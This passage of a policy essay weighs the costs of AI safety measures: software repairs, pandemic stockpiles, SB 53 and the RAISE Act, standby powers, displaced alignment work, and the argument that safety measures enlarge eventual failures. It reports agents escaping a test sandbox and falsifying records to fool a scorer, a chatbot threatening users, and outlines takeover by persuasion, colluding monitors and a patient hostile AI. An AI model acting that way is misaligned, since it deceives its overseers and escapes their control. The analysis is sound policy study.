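Verification still depends on a correct description of what the program should do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and using other, faster methods on larger ones. Good candidates include the encryption code, file readers and sandbox software that millions of systems share, but not an airline's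 whole booking system.

### When a repair pays for itself

Whether repairing a flaw is worth doing anyway depends partly on what attackers learn from the repair. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what changed and attack everyone who hasn't updated. Let e₀ be the chance that criminals would have found and used the flaw without the repair, and D₀ the damage they would have done. Let e₁ and D₁ be the chance and damage of an attack on users who are slow to install the repair, and K the full cost of finding, checking, repairing and installing. The repair pays for itself if

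e₀D₀ − e₁D₁ > K

Suppose criminals would have a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw and doing $20 million of damage without the repair. The repair costs $40,000 and leaves a 5 percent chance that they attack users who are slow to update, doing $2 million of damage. It then has an expected net benefit of $60,000. If users update so slowly that the later attack would do $4 million of damage, the repair has an expected net loss of $40,000. The expected loss is also $40,000 if the later attack would do only $2 million of damage but criminals had just a 0.5 percent chance of finding the flaw without the repair.

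These figures are invented, but slow updates are a real problem. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) for November 6 describes a serious Linux flaw that an Anthropic researcher reported. Linux developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux, had not delivered it by October 31. A security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw signs that someone was already looking for them. Attackers can also be quick, and Markovic (2026), in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*, reports that attacks on another flaw began within nine hours of its disclosure.

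Most software flaws never lead to a known attack. Of roughly 95,000 that researchers catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of exploited flaws by mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) for November 13. VulnCheck found attacks on two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and argues that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful repair effort would also result in few attacks, so the figure doesn't show whether VulnCheck is right.

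Keeping quiet about a flaw is becoming a worse alternative to repairing it. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers, have seen several cases in which AI found a flaw and another researcher later found it independently. They now release repairs more often instead of saving them up. In October, OpenAI's models produced 948 working attacks on Linux that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine, for about $1,300 each, which a criminal group could afford. Cheap searches raise e₀ and strengthen the case for repair, although the extra danger from AI doesn't count in a strict "worth doing anyway" calculation.

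Repairs to widely used software therefore probably pass the test, and repairs to obscure programs often may not. Open-source software also suffers from a market failure, because millions of companies depend on it while the few people who maintain it receive little of the benefit. Paying people to check reports, write repairs and deliver updates would correct this more directly than another large search. Anthropic could also help by making its filters more precise, since those on Fable 5 blocked some of the defensive work that Glasswing is meant to encourage.

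### Quiet years and other hidden costs

Pandemic defences decay between pandemics. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the Canadian province of Ontario stored about 55 million N95 respirators. In December 2017, about two years before covid arrived, the province's auditor reported that more than 80 percent of the emergency stockpile had expired. Defences can also lose political support. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to design. Defences in regular use are less likely to be neglected. A factory that makes influenza vaccines each year keeps its staff and machines ready, while an idle one may not work when a pandemic starts.

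Proofs also need upkeep. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code he proved correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the newest version of the proof software could not verify it, and he expected the repair to take several days. AI can now do much of this work, so upkeep should take developers less time. But if a developer changes the code without updating the proof, users may trust a guarantee that no longer applies.

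Scientists who collect unknown viruses or study how a virus could evade vaccines may learn how to protect people, but they also create samples that could leak and knowledge that attackers could misuse. Respirators and clean air carry almost none of this danger, which is a good reason to prefer them to virus-hunting, even though a new vaccine could save more lives.

A programme can pass the "worth doing anyway" test and still be a poor use of money. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for around $5,000. At that price, a billion dollars would save about 200,000 lives, although those programmes could not absorb unlimited amounts. Pandemic preparation may still be better for people who also count its protection against catastrophe, but it isn't a no-regret choice. In software, the scarce resource is often a maintainer's attention, and Stenberg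 can't repair real flaws while he is rejecting false reports.

Resilience can also become an argument for releasing riskier models. Bernardi and his co-authors present this partly as a benefit, because a better-prepared society could use open-weight models with less harm. That is true if the preparation comes first and works. But if defences halve the damage from each attack and a developer's release then triples the number of attacks, total damage rises by 50 percent. This is a form of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when they are protected. A government could reduce the problem by testing defences before relaxing any rules, and by judging each release on defences that already exist.

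### Against force and persuasion

Both packages would make a hard-power takeover more difficult. An AI could help to create and release a virus to weaken human resistance. Respirators would protect the engineers, police and soldiers needed to keep the power on and shut down hostile computers. They would work even against a new virus, for which a vaccine would take weeks or months to prepare.

A far more capable adversary might use several viruses. If the defences had an independent 80 percent chance of stopping each of five viruses, they would have only a 33 percent chance of stopping all five. The adversary could also attack vaccine factories through their computers, or choose a different weapon. Pandemic defences are much more reliable against natural outbreaks, which aren't designed to exploit their weaknesses.

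Software repairs have a similar limit, because an attacker may need only one remaining flaw. Suppose a system has 948 flaws and an AI has an independent 1 percent chance of finding each. It will almost certainly find at least one. Repairing 90 percent of the flaws still leaves a 62 percent chance that it finds one, while repairing 99 percent reduces that chance to about 9 percent. This favours making a few essential systems extremely secure over modest improvements everywhere. The software that isolates AI agents during tests should be among them, since OpenAI's agents escaped in July through previously unknown flaws.

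Even perfect software would leave other routes open. An AI could steal a password, bribe an employee or exploit a fault in the hardware, which the proof assumes works correctly. If defenders let AI write both the proof and the description of what the program should do, a hostile model could prove the wrong thing. The checker would accept the proof because it doesn't check whether the description matches what people need. Someone independent of that model should therefore write or review the description, which is much shorter than the proof.

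Neither package offers much protection against a takeover by persuasion, because an AI adviser that officials trust needs no virus or software flaw. It might even exaggerate an outbreak to justify emergency powers for systems under its control. Independent wastewater laboratories could expose the false alarm if officials checked with them before acting. For misled voters, Bernardi and his co-authors suggest public awareness campaigns, open investigations and, in extreme cases, repeating an election. A new vote might work against a single false story, but an AI that had earned the public's trust over years could win that vote too.

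## Disclosure laws, standby powers and the effort they displace

Respirators and software repairs work even if nobody outside an AI company knows what it is building, but a government needs that knowledge to judge how much protection is necessary. *Disclosure laws* require developers to report their risks and accidents. *Standby powers* give officials legal authority now to restrict AI later, if it proves dangerous. Neither measure restricts companies much in the meantime, so the direct costs should be low. Less obviously, both take up time that politicians and safety researchers could have spent on something better.

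### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights and respond to incidents. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments. They must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. The full texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which share most of their definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison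 Chart* (2026) lists several of the differences.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
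| Who pays for the regulator | Taxpayers | Large developers |

Both laws define incidents narrowly. A theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that lost its best model to a foreign spy agency might not have to report it. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known. It would probably count only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute each of these conditions. The agents falsified records, but they did so to fool an automated scorer during a hacking test.

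The whistleblower rules are narrow too. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. An engineer in another job who came across a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

Smaller developers that train a model above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but neither law sets a civil penalty for those that don't. A company that gives its weights away and earns little could therefore ignore the rules with little consequence. Large companies can't avoid the rules by moving their headquarters, because the RAISE Act covers any model above the threshold that operates even partly in New York.

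No federal statute yet overrides these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a presidential order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are close to the core of both laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered an earlier draft by the same two sponsors. One of them, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand.

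### What compliance costs

Nobody has published a measured cost of complying with either law. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models to read an earlier, stricter version of the RAISE Act, which included outside audits, and estimate how many hours one company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $560,000, or 0.11 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for the full duties.

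Rinehart opposed the bill and warned that official projections of such costs tend to be too low, so he had no reason to choose a method that would understate them. Still, the figures are machine-generated guesses, and they differ by a factor of almost three for the first year and almost six for later years.

The sponsors of SB 53 argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). If that is right, the law changes less than its list of duties suggests. Its main benefit is then that a company can't quietly drop its framework when a competitor gets ahead, because it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

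However, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. Committing to "appropriate testing" carries less legal risk than committing to 1,000 hours of it. The fine is small for companies of this size, but a lawsuit by the state could embarrass them. Regulators would have to compare successive versions of each framework to see whether the promises are getting vaguer.

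California itself would spend little to carry out SB 53. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's proposal for 2026–27 as ten new posts and about $2.8 million. That is about seven cents per resident.

### Preparing to regulate

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI treats disclosure as one part of a larger plan called "radical optionality" (Bullock, 2026). Under this plan, governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, but hire experts, gather information and prepare flexible legal powers so that they can regulate well if they have to. Bullock argues that a competent agency takes years to build and AI could become dangerous sooner, so officials who wait until the danger is obvious will have to choose between doing nothing and improvising.

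Winter and Bullock claim that the burdens on AI companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear the costs. But the RAISE Act already divides the running costs of New York's new AI office among the large developers. If the office cost $20 million a year and ten companies shared it equally, each would pay $2 million, several times the highest estimate of its paperwork costs. That would still be only 0.4 percent of revenue for the smallest of them. Regret also depends on the total cost, which is the same whoever pays.

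The claim that the burdens are negligible is plausible for reporting but weaker for some other measures on Winter and Bullock's list, such as mandatory government testing before release. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 5 percent. A two-week wait for test results would cost it about $38 million, nearly 70 times Rinehart's highest figure. A government could avoid most of this cost by testing while the company finishes its own tests, but only if it had enough skilled staff. Bullock notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its US counterpart.

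Officials may also misuse the powers. Bullock admits that a libertarian might expect the government to overuse any powers it is given, and he can't rule out abuse. The June recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can support either side. It shows that officials may act hastily on limited evidence, but also that they will stretch an old law if they have no suitable one. A new law could require them to give reasons, let the company appeal quickly, and expire unless legislators renewed it.

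Let K be the cost of building the capacity, p the chance of a crisis in which it is needed, B the benefit of having it then, a the chance of serious abuse and A the harm from that abuse. Preparing is worthwhile if

pB > K + aA

Suppose the capacity costs $500 million over ten years and has a 5 percent chance of being abused in a way that does $5 billion of harm. The total expected cost is then $750 million. If the chance of a crisis is 10 percent, preparation pays if it would save more than $7.5 billion in that crisis, which is plausible for a large cyberattack and even more so for a takeover. In a calm future, the expected loss is $750 million minus any side benefits.

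There would be some side benefits. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, points out that a government that understands AI well can also spot useful applications and foreign threats, and that it needs to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure whatever it thinks of more extreme risks. These benefits might justify the cost of a modest expert agency, but it is harder to believe that they would outweigh the risk of strong emergency powers being abused.

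Winter and Bullock also argue that if AI may transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds is worth its cost. This argument relies entirely on the danger, so it can't show that a measure is worth doing without it. It also justifies virtually every helpful measure, so it can't help an agency choose between two when there is time for only one.

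*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a better argument for starting with information. It distinguishes rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, much as a ban on an ingredient differs from a nutrition label. It argues that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt the second kind, because companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Even the American Enterprise Institute, the think tank that published Rinehart's criticism, has since released a report, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), that calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

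### Do small laws lead to bigger ones?

People who want far stronger measures, such as an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can show it is safe, disagree about whether laws like SB 53 help them. A disclosure law does little to stop a dangerous AI directly, but it might reveal an alarming incident while there is still time to act, and it lets regulators know who can build such systems. It might also make politicians more comfortable with regulating AI. But it could make them less willing to regulate further if they feel they have dealt with the problem, a reaction sometimes called regulation fatigue.

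Recent history fits both views. California's governor vetoed a much stronger bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 the next year. New York followed, and in July 2026 Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. These laws could be a series of steps, but growing public concern could also have produced all three, and the failed 2024 bill may have made SB 53 look moderate. Colorado went the other way in May 2026, when it replaced a broad AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the original.

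Psychologists have studied the related idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Beaman, Cole and colleagues (1983) reviewed this work in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* and found a weak effect. Nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite of the predicted effect.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested policies more directly in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, a series of experiments that included one with people involved in policymaking. When they offered some participants a mild alternative to the tax, signing households up for green energy unless they opted out, support for the tax fell. The researchers concluded that the mild policy gave people false hope of solving the problem painlessly. When participants were told how little it would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and they liked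 the mild policy just as much.

*Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) gives less reason to worry. It found that focusing on personal sustainable behaviour "rarely hinders and can boost" support for climate policy. None of these experiments was about AI, and survey answers may not predict how legislators vote. Still, the practical lesson from Hagmann and colleagues is that supporters of a disclosure law should say plainly how little it does, which is easy to do.

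Even a small risk of fatigue could matter. If a strong law would be worth 50 times as much as a weak one, reducing the strong law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points would cancel the weak law's entire value, and increasing it by 2 points would double that value. No existing study can detect a change that small, so anyone who is confident about whether the weak law helps or hurts the strong law's chances is relying on political judgement.

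A weak law can also legally block a stronger one. SB 53 overrides city and county rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act could do the same to state rules. For those who want more regulation, a weak federal law could be worse than none if it banned stricter state laws, but would do little harm if it allowed them.

### Endorsing and campaigning

Endorsing a bill takes much less effort than getting it passed. Three organisations sponsored SB 53 and did much of the arguing for it. More than 40 others endorsed it, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that mainly does technical work. An endorsement might take a few hours, and endorsing SB 53 drew no support away from a stronger bill, because none was competing with it at the time.

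A group of 20 people that spends a year campaigning for a disclosure bill can't spend that year campaigning for an audit law. A legislator can vote for a popular bill and give up almost nothing, but the one who writes it may have time for only a few major bills a year.

### Who works on AI safety

Researchers also have to choose between projects. Misuse filters, dangerous-capability tests and monitors don't by themselves align a model with its developers' intentions. If the people who build them would otherwise have worked on alignment, an assessment of these defences should include the lost alignment work.

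Few people work on AI safety. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on governance and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Benjamin Todd's larger figure of several thousand covers a broader list of priorities, including security and pandemic defence. By one rough count from 2025, about three people researched US AI policy for every one who tried to get policies adopted.

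Money may be less scarce than people. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest private funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research and said it could spend much more if it received enough good applications. A funder in that position doesn't have to reject an alignment project to pay for a test. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, best known for testing, launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. This suggests that testing doesn't always displace alignment work.

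No leading developer publishes a full breakdown of its safety staff and computing. As a partial substitute, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found few or no papers on some subjects, such as how several AI systems behave together, and doubted that companies would gain much more incentive to study them. Publications are an imperfect guide to safety work, since companies don't publish everything.

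The known episodes suggest that safety work competes mainly with products, rather than with other safety work such as filters or tests. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it, and OpenAI broke up the team that month. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In 2026 Anthropic's security drive and OpenAI's pause had the opposite effect, moving staff from product and capability work to safety and security.

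### Calculating the loss

Let v_m be the value of one unit of effort spent on a measure, v_a its value if spent on the alternative, and d the share of the measure's effort that would otherwise have gone to that alternative. Then

net value = v_m − d × v_a

Suppose a fraction d of the effort a measure requires comes from other safety work, and the rest comes from work with no safety value. The measure is worthwhile if d < v_m / v_a, where v_m is the safety value of a unit of effort spent on the measure and v_a is the value of the same effort spent on the other safety work. If v_m is greater than v_a, the measure is worthwhile even when d is 1.

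Suppose an hour of alignment research is worth four times as much as an hour spent on a disclosure report, so v_m = 1 and v_a = 4. Let d be the share of the time spent on the report that would otherwise have gone to alignment. If company lawyers write the report, d is close to zero, and with d = 0.05 the net value is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the company's alignment researchers write it instead, d might be 0.9, and the net value is 1 − 3.6 = −2.6. The report and its readers are the same in both cases, but the net value is positive only when d is below 0.25.

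The values should measure what one more hour of work adds, not what the average hour adds. One more researcher probably adds less to a team of 500 than to a team of five, so v_a may fall as the alignment field grows.

A small d can still matter when a measure is expensive. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on running its models and a filter adds 1 percent, or $100 million, to that cost. Most of that $100 million would otherwise have gone to profits or new products. But if a tenth would have gone to alignment, alignment loses $10 million a year, about half the UK institute's fund.

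The loss is worst when the measure itself achieves little. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a score for general capability and checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. As Casper and colleagues summarise the study, many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected general capability. A team that worked to raise such a score might have been making the model more capable rather than safer, which would put v_m near zero. The study is two years old and covered the benchmarks of its time, but researchers can repeat its check on any new test before they spend a year on it.

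### How to find out d

The best evidence would show what people did before a measure started and what they would have done without it. A developer could check how many people on its filter team came from alignment and whether it hired replacements. A funder could list the alignment projects it rejected in the same round that it paid for a test. Researchers who turned down an alignment job to work on monitoring could say so in a survey, although people don't always know what they would have done otherwise.

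Sudden changes are especially informative. When a company moves staff to security for three months, its alignment output over the following year gives some idea of how much research it gave up. This estimate requires comparison with a similar company that did not move staff, because research output also varies for other reasons.

Disclosure laws could help here by requiring companies to report how many people and how much computing power they assign to alignment, filters, testing and monitoring. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires this. A few numbers a year would cost little to collect. Companies might relabel ordinary product work as alignment to look better, so the regulator would need clear definitions and occasional checks.

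### Why the loss may be smaller

Effort isn't fully interchangeable. A lawyer who writes safety frameworks can't study a model's internal calculations, for example. This keeps d low for disclosure laws and much of security, but less so for filters and monitors, which need many of the same skills as alignment. Someone who can build the probe in Anthropic's January filter, which reads numbers inside the model, could probably also study how the model reasons. But what the builders learn may be useful for alignment too, and that should count towards v_m.

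Early measures may also bring new people into the field. If each unit of effort on a measure later attracts g units of new alignment work, the formula becomes

net value = v_m − (d − g) × v_a

With v_m = 1, v_a = 4 and d = 0.5, the net value is −1 without recruitment. If g is 0.3, it rises to 0.2. New York's Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which has $55 million in donations and capital according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, could train people in this way. But claims of recruitment are hard to prove. Anthropic's security drive was mostly temporary, so it may have recruited few people permanently.

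AI may also do more of the research itself. If agents can run alignment experiments, a shortage of people matters less, and so does d for human effort. Computing power then becomes the main constraint. An hour of computing spent on monitoring could have been used for an alignment experiment, so d for computing may rise as d for people falls. People would still have to check the agents' results, and if a developer needed its few best judges for both that and the defence, the defence would still displace research effort.

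### Disclosure and standby powers in a takeover

Disclosure could give useful warning of a hard-power takeover, because both laws call for developers to assess the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. But the reports may arrive too late. OpenAI's first missed warning, in late May 2026, came about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Under the schedule described in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a summary for April to June would be due by July 30, more than two weeks after the attack. A duty to report serious near misses within days would be more useful against a fast-moving AI than a longer quarterly summary.

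Standby powers are most valuable in this scenario. Officials who already had the legal authority, technical staff and contact details could order data centres to disconnect a hostile system within hours. As with a recall, any copies they couldn't find or reach would keep running. An agency with the legal authority but no experts might also switch off the wrong system.

The present laws offer little protection against a takeover by persuasion. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control. An AI that defrauded a bank of $2 billion could qualify. One that spent three years steering officials' decisions, with their consent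 at every step, probably would not, because it would involve no single incident or obvious damage. Legislators could add manipulation to the risks that developers must assess, but they would first need a definition precise enough to distinguish it from good advice.

Strong standby powers could make such a takeover easier, because a trusted AI could persuade officials to use them against a rival, as it might with a recall. Requiring court approval and automatic expiry would help, as long as the judges and legislators didn't rely on the same AI. Expertise is the safest part of radical optionality in this scenario, because a government whose staff can examine a model's behaviour themselves depends less on the model's own statements, and those staff have no power to shut anything down.

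## The argument that safety measures make the eventual failure worse

The drawbacks counted so far are mostly side effects, such as blocked work or lost research time. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that a safety measure can also do harm by succeeding. If it prevents early failures, developers will keep building more powerful systems, and the eventual failure will be much larger.

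### The climber and the chalk

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. If you refuse, she breaks a few bones, but if you give it to her, she will climb higher before she falls and may die.

The argument about AI has four premises:

1. *Certain failure*: a safety failure will occur.
2. *Getting worse*: the greater AI's expected power at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
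3. *Comparison*: you expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure with the safety measure than without it.
4. *Common decency*: if you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't take it.

The conclusion is that you shouldn't adopt the measure. Cappelen and colleagues suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the July break-in at Hugging Face would not count. The premises require only that the expected damage rise with the height of the fall, so luck can still decide whether the climber lands on spikes or on pillows.

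In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader asked whether it simply assumes its conclusion. The objection has some merit. A footnote gives a more careful version of the second premise, in which ranking actions by the expected height of the fall also ranks them by how badly things will go. With the third premise, the conclusion then follows almost immediately. The first premise makes the second believable, because if some climbers never fall, chalk could raise the average height of the falls that do happen and still save lives.

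The argument does not apply to every safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilising surgical instruments, using checklists in aircraft maintenance and locking the front door, because none of these obviously makes the danger grow. They grant that checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, but think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this. They would worry more if a single aircraft were about to carry millions of people.

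In at least one clear case, a safeguard led an AI developer to release a model it might otherwise have withheld. Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from the public in April 2026, then released a model of the same class in June because it judged its filters strong enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that such decisions will become common. Developers can at first argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, but once models are capable enough to be dangerous, developers have to argue that something prevents the harm. A better safeguard can then justify releasing a more dangerous model.

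### Optimists, mitigators and holists

One of several replies Cappelen and colleagues consider comes from *optimists*, who deny that failure is certain. They need to show that safety improves faster than the danger grows. Making disasters rarer is not enough, because the longer a disaster is delayed, the more powerful the AI will be when it comes. A steady 10 percent chance of failure each year gives a 99.5 percent chance of at least one failure over 50 years. If the chance starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the total chance of ever failing is only about 19 percent.

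The paper gives reasons to doubt that safety can improve this fast. Every safeguard depends on *bottlenecks*, such as programmers, regulators and physical off-switches, which are never perfectly reliable. Near-perfect safety also requires precision that destruction does not. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Even if developers use AI to strengthen their defences, the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a catastrophe.

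Bottlenecks limit each safeguard, but several together can be much more reliable, just as two independent approvers are harder to fool than one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that different techniques may share a weakness, for example if AI monitors collude with the systems they watch. Adding layers doesn't remove a shared risk, such as every approver relying on the same AI adviser. A 2 percent chance of failure each year would be too high to keep us safe for thousands of years, but failure in any one year would still be unlikely.

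*Mitigators* accept that failure will come and try to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. This challenges the second premise, because with a net, a higher fall need not do more damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces bottlenecks too, and that damage is harder to undo than to cause, just as a ripple in a pond is harder to remove than to make.

They also argue that mitigation could backfire by making the time of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year, so that a failure in year 5 does 32 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely in year 3 or year 7, the average date is the same, but the expected damage is 68 units. The arithmetic is right, but a mitigation that reduced the damage by more than 53 percent would still be worth having. It is also hard to see why a stockpile of respirators would change the timing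 of an AI failure so much.

The paper does not object to ordinary mitigation, such as antiviral drugs against a virus released by an AI, unless it encourages faster AI development. In its climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher and give her something to grab as she fell. The paper says adding them could be a great idea.

*Holists* look beyond the first failure. Some hope to learn from it, and others think the benefits of AI would outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a dangerous gamble. A third group believes the catastrophe will happen whatever people do. The paper illustrates this view with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be 15 times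 as deadly. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the later AI disasters may not be inevitable, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

This answer makes the argument depend on what people do after a small failure. Suppose an early failure does 10 units of damage and a later one does 15. The safety measure prevents the early failure but not the later one. Let s be the chance that the early failure, if it happens, leads people to prevent the later one. Expected damage is 15 with the measure and 10 + 15(1 − s) without it, so the measure does harm only if

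s > 10/15, or about 67 percent

Allowing an early failure does little good if people then carry on as before, because the larger failure could still follow. But suppose the early failure would do 10 units of damage and the later one 1,000. A safety measure that prevents only the early failure then does harm on average if that failure would have had more than a 1 percent chance of preventing the later one. The argument is therefore strongest when the last failure would be vastly worse than the first.

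### Would an early failure stop the climb?

Cappelen and colleagues published the paper in *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025. The most useful published replies concern closely related arguments. In *AI Survival Stories*, for example, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) argue that preventing AI accidents may remove the warnings that could persuade people to ban dangerous research. They note that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but admit that cars kill more than a million people a year and have not been banned.

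In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred find this argument compelling but doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. Companies might present a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and a very large one might come too late. There may also be no warning, because an AI with hostile aims could behave well until it was powerful enough to win.

The possibility of a patient, hostile AI is also the best objection to the climbing argument, because it undermines the third premise. Such an AI's first serious failure would come at about the same level of power whether or not developers had left out a safety measure, so a measure that might expose it sooner could only help. The objection is weaker for ordinary accidents and human misuse, which can happen before the AI becomes powerful.

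Sterri and Skjelbred also question whether it is right to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they don't support causing accidents or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to put more effort into using accidents to change policy after they happen, which is a much milder proposal than withholding safety measures.

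*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, doubts that people are ready to make good use of such accidents. It observes that when an AI misbehaves unexpectedly, its developer tends to retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. If that continues, s may be low.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) gives a more specific reason to believe the third premise. He argues that company leaders and politicians are unlikely to release an AI while they can see unsolved safety problems. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the ones they can't see or understand. He recommends making the hidden problems visible instead.

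A commenter on Dai's post doubted that leaders stop for visible problems. About a week after the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Grok's developer, xAI. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its safety tests, and released a replacement in November. Better alignment probably sped up that release. Chalk matters most to developers who would otherwise stop. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with very weak safeguards, so better ones would have made less difference to its plans.

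There are similar arguments about misuse. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment may do more harm than good because it makes AI easier for malicious people to control. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, is sceptical of this argument. As with the climber, any added harm has to be compared with the harm that alignment prevents.

Another reader in the forum discussion objected that the paper overlooks a pause in AI development, the safety measure many people most want. A pause is like persuading the climber to come down. It does not fit the third premise because it keeps AI from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues do mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

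### When a measure reduces expected damage

The argument looks quite different if failure is likely but not certain. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that nobody should be completely sure of an AI Armageddon, although a failure that kills 10,000 people would be far smaller. In a December 2025 response to critics, two of them wrote with Goldstein that the difficulties of alignment lower its chance of success but don't prove it will fail.

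Let f₀ be the chance of failure without a measure and D₀ the damage it would do, and let f₁ and D₁ be the chance and damage with the measure. The measure reduces expected damage if

f₁D₁ < f₀D₀, which is the same as D₁/D₀ < f₀/f₁

A measure that increases the damage of a failure from 10 to 15 does harm if failure is certain either way. If it reduces the chance of failure from 1 to 0.6, expected damage falls from 10 to 9, so the measure helps. It would break even if it increased the damage by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, but here the factor is only 1.5.

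| Chance of failure with the measure, if failure is certain without it | Break-even growth in damage |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 90% | 1.1 times |
| 60% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

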